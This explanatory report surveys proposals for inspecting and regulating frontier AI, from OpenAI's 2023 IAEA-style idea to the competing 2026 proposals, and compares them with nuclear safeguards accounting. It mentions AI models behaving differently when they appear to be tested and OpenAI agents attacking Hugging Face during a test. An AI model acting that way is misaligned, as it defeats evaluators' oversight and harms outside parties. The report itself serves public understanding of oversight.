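# AI developers' calls for international inspection and regulation of frontier AI

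## What frontier AI is and what inspecting it means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions across most academic subjects and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese. Since 2023, several of those companies have asked for outside inspection and regulation of their most advanced work. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower progress, with outside evaluators working inside each company to confirm the slowdown.

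*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category as other models improve.

Much of the case for inspection rests on a few severe dangers, including biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. If a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, a legislator or a rival government has to decide whether to believe it. The evidence they could examine depends on how the company made the model.

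### Who builds the models and who tests them

The leading American developers include Google, Meta, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which publish many of their best models for anyone to download.

Independent evaluators test developers' models, usually by agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit, is among the best known. Anthropic began giving it employee-like access in October 2026, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

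Governments also test frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, examines models before release but cannot compel a company to hand one over. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile that arrangement is: in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and 17 days passed before access resumed. The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both bodies belong to an international network whose ten members, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International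 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), do not include China.

### From chips to copies

Developing a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, which are graphics processing units or similar parts that perform many calculations at once. They stand in data centres that belong either to the developer or to a firm that rents out computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An inspector could detect activity on that scale by counting the chips, reading the electricity meters and comparing both with purchase records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also discusses pointing cameras at the chips to catch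 anyone who adds, removes or tampers with them. These checks help establish how many large models the developer has trained, though they reveal nothing about biology. The number matters in the example because a company could submit one harmless model for testing and hide a more dangerous one.

The next stage is pre-training. Developers gather an enormous amount of text, often with images and audio, clean it, and run it through the model. The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are initially arbitrary. It predicts what comes next in the text, the training software measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to make the next prediction slightly better. The numbers that record the connection strengths are called weights. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode broad knowledge of the world, including some microbiology.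 The total number of arithmetic operations in the run is called the training compute, and some laws already apply to models based on this number.

For this stage, an inspector could examine the training data, the code, the chips' logs and any copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. The data matter most for the biological claim, because developers can remove documents that contain dangerous knowledge before training starts. An inspector could read the filtering rules and sample the documents that passed.

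The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Developers refine it in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. A person or a program scores the model's answers, and training shifts the weights towards producing answers that score well. This is how models learn to reason in writing before they answer (the "chain of thought"), to operate software, and to refuse certain requests. Gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, so an inspector who watched only the initial training run would miss a growing part of what makes a model powerful. Inspectors can also examine the scoring rules, the intermediate versions, and the test results that developers collect between rounds.

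Post-training also makes the developer's claim ambiguous. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and a test that only counts refusals does not show whether it can. To find out, an inspector would want to test a version of the model without the refusal training.

Staff usually start using a model before the public does, and some models never leave the company. Outsiders know especially little about this internal deployment. It matters more now because developers use their models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says risks now emerge earlier, during development. An inspector could examine who runs which version, under what restrictions, and what has gone wrong. Companies can choose to let outsiders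 examine this stage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Employees are also a source of evidence. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. In the biological example, the staff would know whether colleagues are running a version of the model with the safeguards switched off.

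Release takes two forms. In the first, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet. It adds other software around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions or answers, and it can watch for misuse and alter the system at any time. Anyone can test the public product, but an inspector with more access could also examine the usage logs, the incident reports and the filter's error rate. A good filter may make the developer's claim true of the product even though it is false of the model behind it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

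The second form of release is to publish the weights. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run it. The developer cannot recall the file or keep its filter attached, and people who download it can remove the model's refusals more easily than they could on the developer's servers. Theft has much the same effect. An inspector concerned about copying would check who has access to the file, and could monitor traffic in and out of the data centre for signs that someone is moving it. Some of a model's ability can spread without the file, because a rival can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

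Published models are not far behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on hacking tests about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap may be different in biology. But if it is similar, knowing that a claim about one closed model is true would be of little help in judging what the public can download the following year.

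### Evaluation, audit, inspection and verification

These four words describe different activities, though proposals often use them interchangeably. A developer could do well on one while failing another.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test the biological claim, a tester might give the model a set of laboratory questions and have specialists mark the answers, or compare how far novices get on a harmless practice task with and without the model. Most developers run evaluations themselves. A result showing that the model helped is stronger evidence than one showing that it didn't, because a tester who finds no help may have asked the wrong questions or failed to draw out the model's relevant knowledge. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept the tasks the same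 but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to supposed employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. A tester who appears to work for an AI company may therefore see better behaviour than other users would.

An audit is an outside check of a developer's practices and claims against a stated standard. An auditor of the biological claim would check whether the company followed its own testing rules, whether it released the same version it tested, and whether anyone softened the results before publication. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so any audit of the claim today would partly rely on trusting the developer. Some of the standards that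 audits need are also missing. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what information evaluators working inside a company should be able to access.

Inspection means direct examination of sites, systems, records or staff by an outside body with a right of access. That right distinguishes it from most current practice, in which auditors work under a contract that the company has signed. An inspector can visit even if the company objects, examine the model in its current state and question the people who trained it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres, chip factories and chip stores as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

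Outsiders do very little inspection in this sense at AI companies today, even when they see a great deal. Anthropic gave METR high access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact non-public information. It then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers had to trust METR for much of the rest.

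Verification is how one party establishes that another is keeping an agreement, though Brundage and colleagues use the word more loosely, for confirming any specific claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a closely related example, in which states agree that developers must test future frontier models for the help they give with weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. If the United States and China signed such an agreement and an American evaluator passed an American model, Beijing would learn almost nothing, because it needs to know that the tested model is the one now running in American data centres, and that no other model is running in a data centre Washington never declared. The second is harder to establish, since no test of a declared model can settle it. Baker and colleagues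 add that even perfect verification shows only that a model met the rule. Showing that a particular test score keeps anyone safe from a biological weapon requires a separate argument.

### Six questions to put to any proposal

In a proposal, "independent oversight" of frontier AI may mean any of these activities, at any stage from the chips to the copies of the model. The answers to six questions show which activities and stages the proposal covers.

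1. What does it cover? A rule about released models would leave the developer free to run an untested version internally, however dangerous its knowledge of pathogens.
2. Where does the limit lie? Somebody has to choose a measured level at which duties begin or development must stop. Candidates include training compute, scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.
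3. Who inspects? It could be a firm that the developer pays, a body that the industry funds, a government agency or an international organisation, and the same finding about biological risk will carry different weight from each.
4. What may the inspectors see? With the public product alone they can test the filter. To learn what the model knows they need deeper access, perhaps to the weights, the training records and the staff.
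5. How would cheating come to light? The developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or train another at an undeclared site.
6. What follows a breach? If the model turns out to give real help with a weapon, somebody needs the authority to stop its use, and that power may come too late once copies of the weights are in other hands.

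## What AI developers have asked for since 2023

Most of the regulation that AI developers have asked for is domestic. When OpenAI and Anthropic describe mandatory tests or audits, they usually mean ones that Congress would require of companies operating in the United States. Their international proposals are looser, and several call for shared standards, so that governments would test models and report accidents in the same way while each policed its own companies. In May 2023, OpenAI went further and proposed an international authority that could inspect AI projects directly, but it has been vaguer about inspection since.

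### May 2023: a licence and an international inspector

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that OpenAI also used the hearing to call for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

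Six days later, Altman and fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the international idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even a machine with general human abilities. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

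They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either through a government-led project that merged existing efforts or through an agreement to limit how fast capability grows each year. They also expected the world would eventually need an international authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how developers deployed and secured their models. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. Companties could start by voluntarily adopting some of the future agency's rules, and individual countries could then put them into law.

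The three founders meant the threshold to be high, and probably no system built by that year would have met it. They thought the risks of the systems then on sale were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and they wanted companies and open-source projects to build models below the threshold without licences or audits. They also wanted the agency to concentrate on threats to human survival and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

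They gave no figure for the threshold, did not name the countries that would have to join, and did not explain what would happen if a government turned the inspectors away. Near the end they argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because that would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. Their own plan has the same difficulty to some degree, since inspectors would also need surveillance to find secret projects.

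Other companies joined the debate within weeks. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Google preferred to leave regulation to the agencies that already supervised each industry, with a technical agency to coordinate them.

### 2024 and 2025: promises and disclosure

The next international step was a voluntary pledge by sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below those levels. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company chose its own levels, and no outside body gained the right to check them.

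Later that year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest models to have safety plans and undergo outside audits. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it in September.

Anthropic's position was more divided. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described mixed feelings about the bill. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law could have imposed pointless work and missed the main dangers. He thought that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort would very likely go to items that turned out to matter little. That figure is an impression, but he wrote that Anthropic had run into the problem several times with its own voluntary safety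 policy.

Anthropic asked for transparency rules first. These would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents, and legislators could later use that information to write narrower rules. In 2025 the company supported laws of this kind in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act), and it also wanted a federal version.

OpenAI moved further from its original request. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. Licensing a company differs from approving a model, but an agency that can withdraw a company's licence can also block the release of its models, so his answer looks like a retreat from his 2023 position. That October, OpenAI (2025) began a submission to the White House science office by saying that American leadership "ensures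 that AI will be built to benefit as many people as possible".

The comparison with the IAEA returned in February 2026, when Altman told a summit in New Delhi that the world might need something similar to coordinate on AI. In May Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested that the United States use its lead to start a global governance body that China might join. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that the body could resemble the IAEA. Lehane's reported remarks, made at a press briefing, dealt with who might join and what the body might achieve, and did not mention a right to enter data centres.

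### June 2026: who may block a release

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for a US law. The proposals had much in common, including mandatory testing of the most capable models, protection of model weights and prompt reporting of serious incidents, but they differed on what the government could do if a model failed.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require developers to submit the most capable models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now CAISSI) before public release. The centre would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings along with its response. The developer would still decide whether to release the model. If the centre missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. That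 default would matter a great deal on the centre's present small budget, though OpenAI wanted Congress to build up its funding and expertise before the requirement began.

The plan would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Organisations certified by the centre would periodically assess internal deployment, security, and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Employees who reported serious risks would be protected from retaliation. In return, OpenAI wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

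Amodei's essay that month set out a stronger power. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies planes in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

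The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or reverse its release.

This was a large change for Anthropic, which had spent the previous year asking mainly for disclosure. Amodei justified it by saying that the risks had become concrete. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had shown that frontier systems could threaten banks and infrastructure. He also saw a danger in the power he was proposing, so he wanted to confine it to the four risks and protect against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The essay contains no figure for the compute threshold and does not discuss how a government could reverse the release of weights.

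The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a clause-by-clause review of the OpenAI plan under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The review treats the power to block a release as the central question and points out that OpenAI's evaluator lacks it. OpenAI argued that a strong system needs several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper. Publicity might restrain a company that fears for its reputation, but a company that has already decided to accept a bad result could publish it and release the model anyway.

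Neither OpenAI's nor Amodei's proposal would bring in foreign inspectors. OpenAI hoped the existing network of national safety institutes would develop shared methods that governments could eventually use to assess whether agreed safeguards were working. Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules, share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but China would start outside the coalition and face tighter export controls.

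### July 2026: an international forum and a standards body

In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Altman proposed a forum led by the United States that would set accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Governments and independent experts would take part, and the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and reduce the commercial pressure to race. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology, so the forum's influence would come from offering this rather than from inspection. This might work well with countries that have no frontier models of their own, but China has them and would have less to gain from joining.

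Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his proposal two weeks later in the essay "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age". He asked the United States to set up a standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. FINRA is the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government regulator's supervision. The industry would pay for Hassabis's body, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

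Compared with Google's stance in 2023, this is a move towards a dedicated AI regulator, though the companies would fund it. TechNews' *監管前沿 AI 刻不容緩，Demis Hassabis 籲美國設立獨立標準機構* (2026) reported from Taiwan that Hassabis thought international regulators needed to act at once, but the body he described would get its authority from the US government. A Chinese developer would have no obvious reason to submit a model to that body unless it wanted to sell the model in the United States.

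In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories made their own appeal in a signed letter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts the letter among the calls that led up to OpenAI's proposal in November. The signatures are evidence of concern among the people who build the models, but they did not commit any of the employers to anything.

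### September 2026: slowing down

In September, both companies began to ask for rules about the speed of development as well as the safety of each model. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before adjourning. The requirements would apply to the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems, not to startups. He also wanted compatible international standards for measuring capabilities and for deciding when development should slow or stop.

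OpenAI still preferred a federal system but would support state laws in the meantime. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that assess AI risks and another to regulate AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his view about speed because AI was now doing more of the work of building its successors, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that training continue at a slower rate, arguing that developers could use even an extra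 year or two before models reached critical levels to make them much safer.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of others.
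2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult for competitors, so they would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously.

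The first step is the only one a company could take alone, and Amodei presents it as the key to verifying the other commitments. It would help American developers trust one another. It is less useful for the third step, because China would have to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, and the United States would need equivalent access in China.

OpenAI followed with its own international plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. It asked for a mechanism to align national and international standards, and for common measurements and incident reports. It wanted the United States to lead. Curi (2026) explained in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that safety institutes around the world would help set the standards through the American testing centre. The incident rules would cover failures during testing as well as in public use,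 which matters because the Hugging Face attack happened in a test.

Altman took these ideas to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping humans in control, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to have secure channels for reporting incidents. He said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

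Altman's speech came closer to international verification than OpenAI's American plans had, but exchanging test results is a much weaker form of verification than sending inspectors. He asked for evidence that countries could compare, whereas in 2023 he and his colleagues had asked for an authority that could collect it.

Amodei told the same meeting that the risks were too large for any one company to manage. Both men promised to slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out, however, that both of their companies had released new models in the week or so since the men first called for a slower pace. The releases don't contradict Amodei's essay, which asked for slower progress and more checking, but they show how little the public can tell about whether companies are slowing down.

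The larger obstacle was the American government, which OpenAI was asking to lead the effort. President Trump had told the UN the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

### 30 November 2026: two proposals in one day

Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals on 30 November. Amodei's was for legislators. OpenAI addressed the other laboratories.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for an American law. The first would require developers to complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would require tests by government agencies or private organisations that they license. The third would require embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls,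 as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

The last two principles concern speed. The first is a limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Amodei suggested a waiting period before a much more capable model could help develop its successors. The second would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. In September he had wanted developers to agree on such limits with government support, but he now wanted the law to set them.

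In June he had written about letting the government block or reverse a model's deployment. In November he proposed that it also be able to block internal training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined administrative process.

Amodei wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single defector could put the public at risk. He still offered some voluntary measures. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model before letting it do research to improve future models, and it had delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. No rival or regulator can yet hold the company to either measure.

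The essay also repeated the international step from September, in which the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Amodei also wanted to block China's remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation. He thinks these measures make a domestic slowdown safe because they would keep China from catching up in the meantime. They would also make an agreement harder to reach, because Beijing would have to accept limits on its AI while Washington tried to keep it behind, and Chinese negotiators may reasonably ask what their country would get in return.

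In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers should agree on evolving limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

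OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea eight days earlier. He wanted developers to promise not to cross common limits until they understood their models better and had stronger tools to monitor them. They would also agree on ways to check one another's safety claims, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Competitors would carry out these checks without government involvement.

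Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They pointed to a pause in training and testing in September, which they said had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. But Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

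A rule that a developer must demonstrate safeguards before moving on could be strict if someone independent judged the demonstration. Otherwise, each company would decide for itself whether it had passed. OpenAI's 2023 proposal included a similar limit on the growth of capability and an international authority to enforce it. The 2026 version omits the authority, although the systems it was supposed to inspect are now much closer to being built.

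### Developers that have objected or promised less

Other large companies have mostly been more cautious, and some have objected openly. In 2025 they had to decide whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI says it was the first American company to sign. Meta refused that July, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation.

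A company that refuses one set of rules may still accept other outside scrutiny. Meta voluntarily let METR examine its internal models in early 2026. Musk's record is also mixed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI that same year.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, has been a prominent critic. In June 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, accused Amodei of believing that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that developers make AI safer by working in the open. His accusation is a version of the worry about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules to keep out competitors. Nvidia also has an interest, since it sells more chips when more companies train models and would lose customers in China under the export controls Amodei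 supports.

The companies that want regulation have tried to answer this charge. OpenAI would exempt small developers and researchers far from the frontier. Altman told the Security Council that standards should support both open and closed models and should not lock in today's leaders. The exemptions would help startups that stay small, but a new company that reached the frontier would still face costs that OpenAI could absorb more easily, so it would matter who pays for testing.

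Zhipu signed the safety commitments made in Seoul, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, adopted domestic ones in December 2024. The 17 companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be more open about their safety work. Neither document gives foreign inspectors access. The most prominent Chinese proposal for an international AI organisation came from the government. Premier Li Qiang suggested one in July 2025 to promote cooperation, and did not present it as an inspectorate.

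### The main proposals compared

The table applies the six questions from the previous section to the main proposals. The last column also covers what would happen if a model failed a test, because several proposals deal with dangerous models but leave open what to do about a company that breaks the rules. A dash marks a question that the texts and reports discussed above do not settle.

| Proposal | What it covers | Where the limit lies | Who inspects | What they may see | How cheating comes to light | What follows a breach or failed test |
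|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023; international inspection | Projects approaching superintelligence | Capability or computing power; no figure | An international authority | The systems themselves, plus audits | Tracking of computing power and energy | Limits on deployment |
| OpenAI, June 2026; US law | Models before release; periodic checks of internal use | Capability; no figure | The federal testing centre, certified assessors and auditors | Models, safeguards, security and internal monitoring | Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers | Penalties for breaking the rules; no power to block release |
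| Amodei, June 2026; US law | Frontier models, for four risks | Training compute; no figure | A government agency or authorised private testers | — | Incident reports and outside tests | Government can block or reverse deployment |
| Hassabis, July 2026; US-led body | Frontier models before release | — | An industry-funded body under US oversight | — | — | The body could slow the industry |
| Amodei, September 2026; company, industry and global steps | Training processes and finished models | Limits on the rate of progress; no figure | Embedded outside evaluators | Access like an employee's | Evaluators check commitments; open between countries | — |
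| OpenAI, September 2026; international standards | Testing, risk assessment, human control and incidents | — | — | — | Shared measurements and incident reports | — |
| Amodei, 30 November 2026; US law | Training, internal use and release | — | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Safety practices and risk controls | Embedded evaluators and incident disclosure | Government can block release, training and internal use |
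| OpenAI, 30 November 2026; agreement among developers | Progress towards superintelligence | Perplexity suggested; no figure | Nobody named | — | — | None stated |

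## How nuclear inspection works and what of it carries over to AI

The IAEA, which OpenAI took as its model in 2023, checks that governments use nuclear material only for the purposes they have agreed to. It calls this work safeguards. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 countries and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to its summary of the year. Inspectors concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, because in practice a country needs one or the other to build a bomb. AI has no exact equivalent, though chips come closest.

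### What inspectors do

Of the 190 countries, 182 had agreements covering all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. A government starts by declaring its material and sites. It has to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and later supplies the layout, how much material the plant will hold and how that material will move through it. Inspectors compare these plans with the actual building and choose where to take measurements.

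The plant's operator keeps a ledger of everything that comes in and goes out, and periodically measures what is there. The IAEA compares its role to a bank audit. Inspectors check the plant's books against the government's reports, then make sure the material exists by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation, and sending small samples to the agency's laboratories. They may also look for traces of material the plant should never have handled. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material or run the equipment in secret.

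Inspectors have to plan for cheating. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and nuclear material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection. An AI company could borrow chips in the same way.

At the end of each period, inspectors examine whether the books balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

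If a plant opens the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, its books should show 110 kg. If the operator finds only 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. When the material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, any gap points to a problem that inspectors should investigate. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the IAEA expects a gap because no instrument is exact.

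### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large a gap matters. This is the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. The agency estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, and pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks. Its traditional goal has therefore been to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month.

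The IAEA's figure is partly a practical choice. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore thinks the agency is already short of money.

Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, shows how hard it can be to detect such a loss. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) put its capacity at up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The plant was still unfinished in January 2023, when SRS Watch (2023) reported an industry estimate of 6.6 tonnes. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, wrote that measurement errors at plants of this type were typically about 1%. With 8 tonnes a year, that gives:

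- 1% of 8,000 kg = 80 kg
- 80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

A theft of 8 kg would be 0.1% of the year's plutonium, a tenth of the measurement error, so inspectors who found the accounts 8 kg short could not tell whether any plutonium had been stolen.

Lyman also gives a formula for the smallest loss that the books alone could be expected to reveal: 3.29 × the relative measurement error × the amount of plutonium handled between counts. The alarm is set 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so that a plant with no loss triggers it only 5% of the time. For inspectors to catch a real loss 95% of the time, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm, which brings the total to 3.29. For 8 tonnes and a 1% error, the smallest detectable loss is about 263 kg. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated 246 kg for Rokkasho in 1990, more than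 30 significant quantities. With monthly counts, the formula gives about 22 kg for each month, still nearly three significant quantities.

This difficulty arose at working plants, though instruments may have improved since Lyman wrote. At a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, the unaccounted plutonium had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Much of it was powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator could measure the powder only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. Reducing the unaccounted plutonium to below 10 kg took more than two years after the gap became public and cost $100 million in cleaning and new equipment.

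Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which AI developers hold up as a model, cannot rely on its accounts of nuclear material alone. Unlike AI inspection so far, it does have an agreed numerical target, and everyone can see when it falls short.

### Looking for undeclared work

Accurate accounts of nuclear material at declared plants do not reveal a secret plant. In the early 1990s the IAEA learned of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries that had comprehensive safeguards agreements. In 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can adopt. The IAEA describes the protocol's main aim as assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities".

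A country that adopts the protocol declares much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and opens more places to inspectors. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice before it inspects a location the country has not declared, but two hours can be enough for some inspections at declared plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

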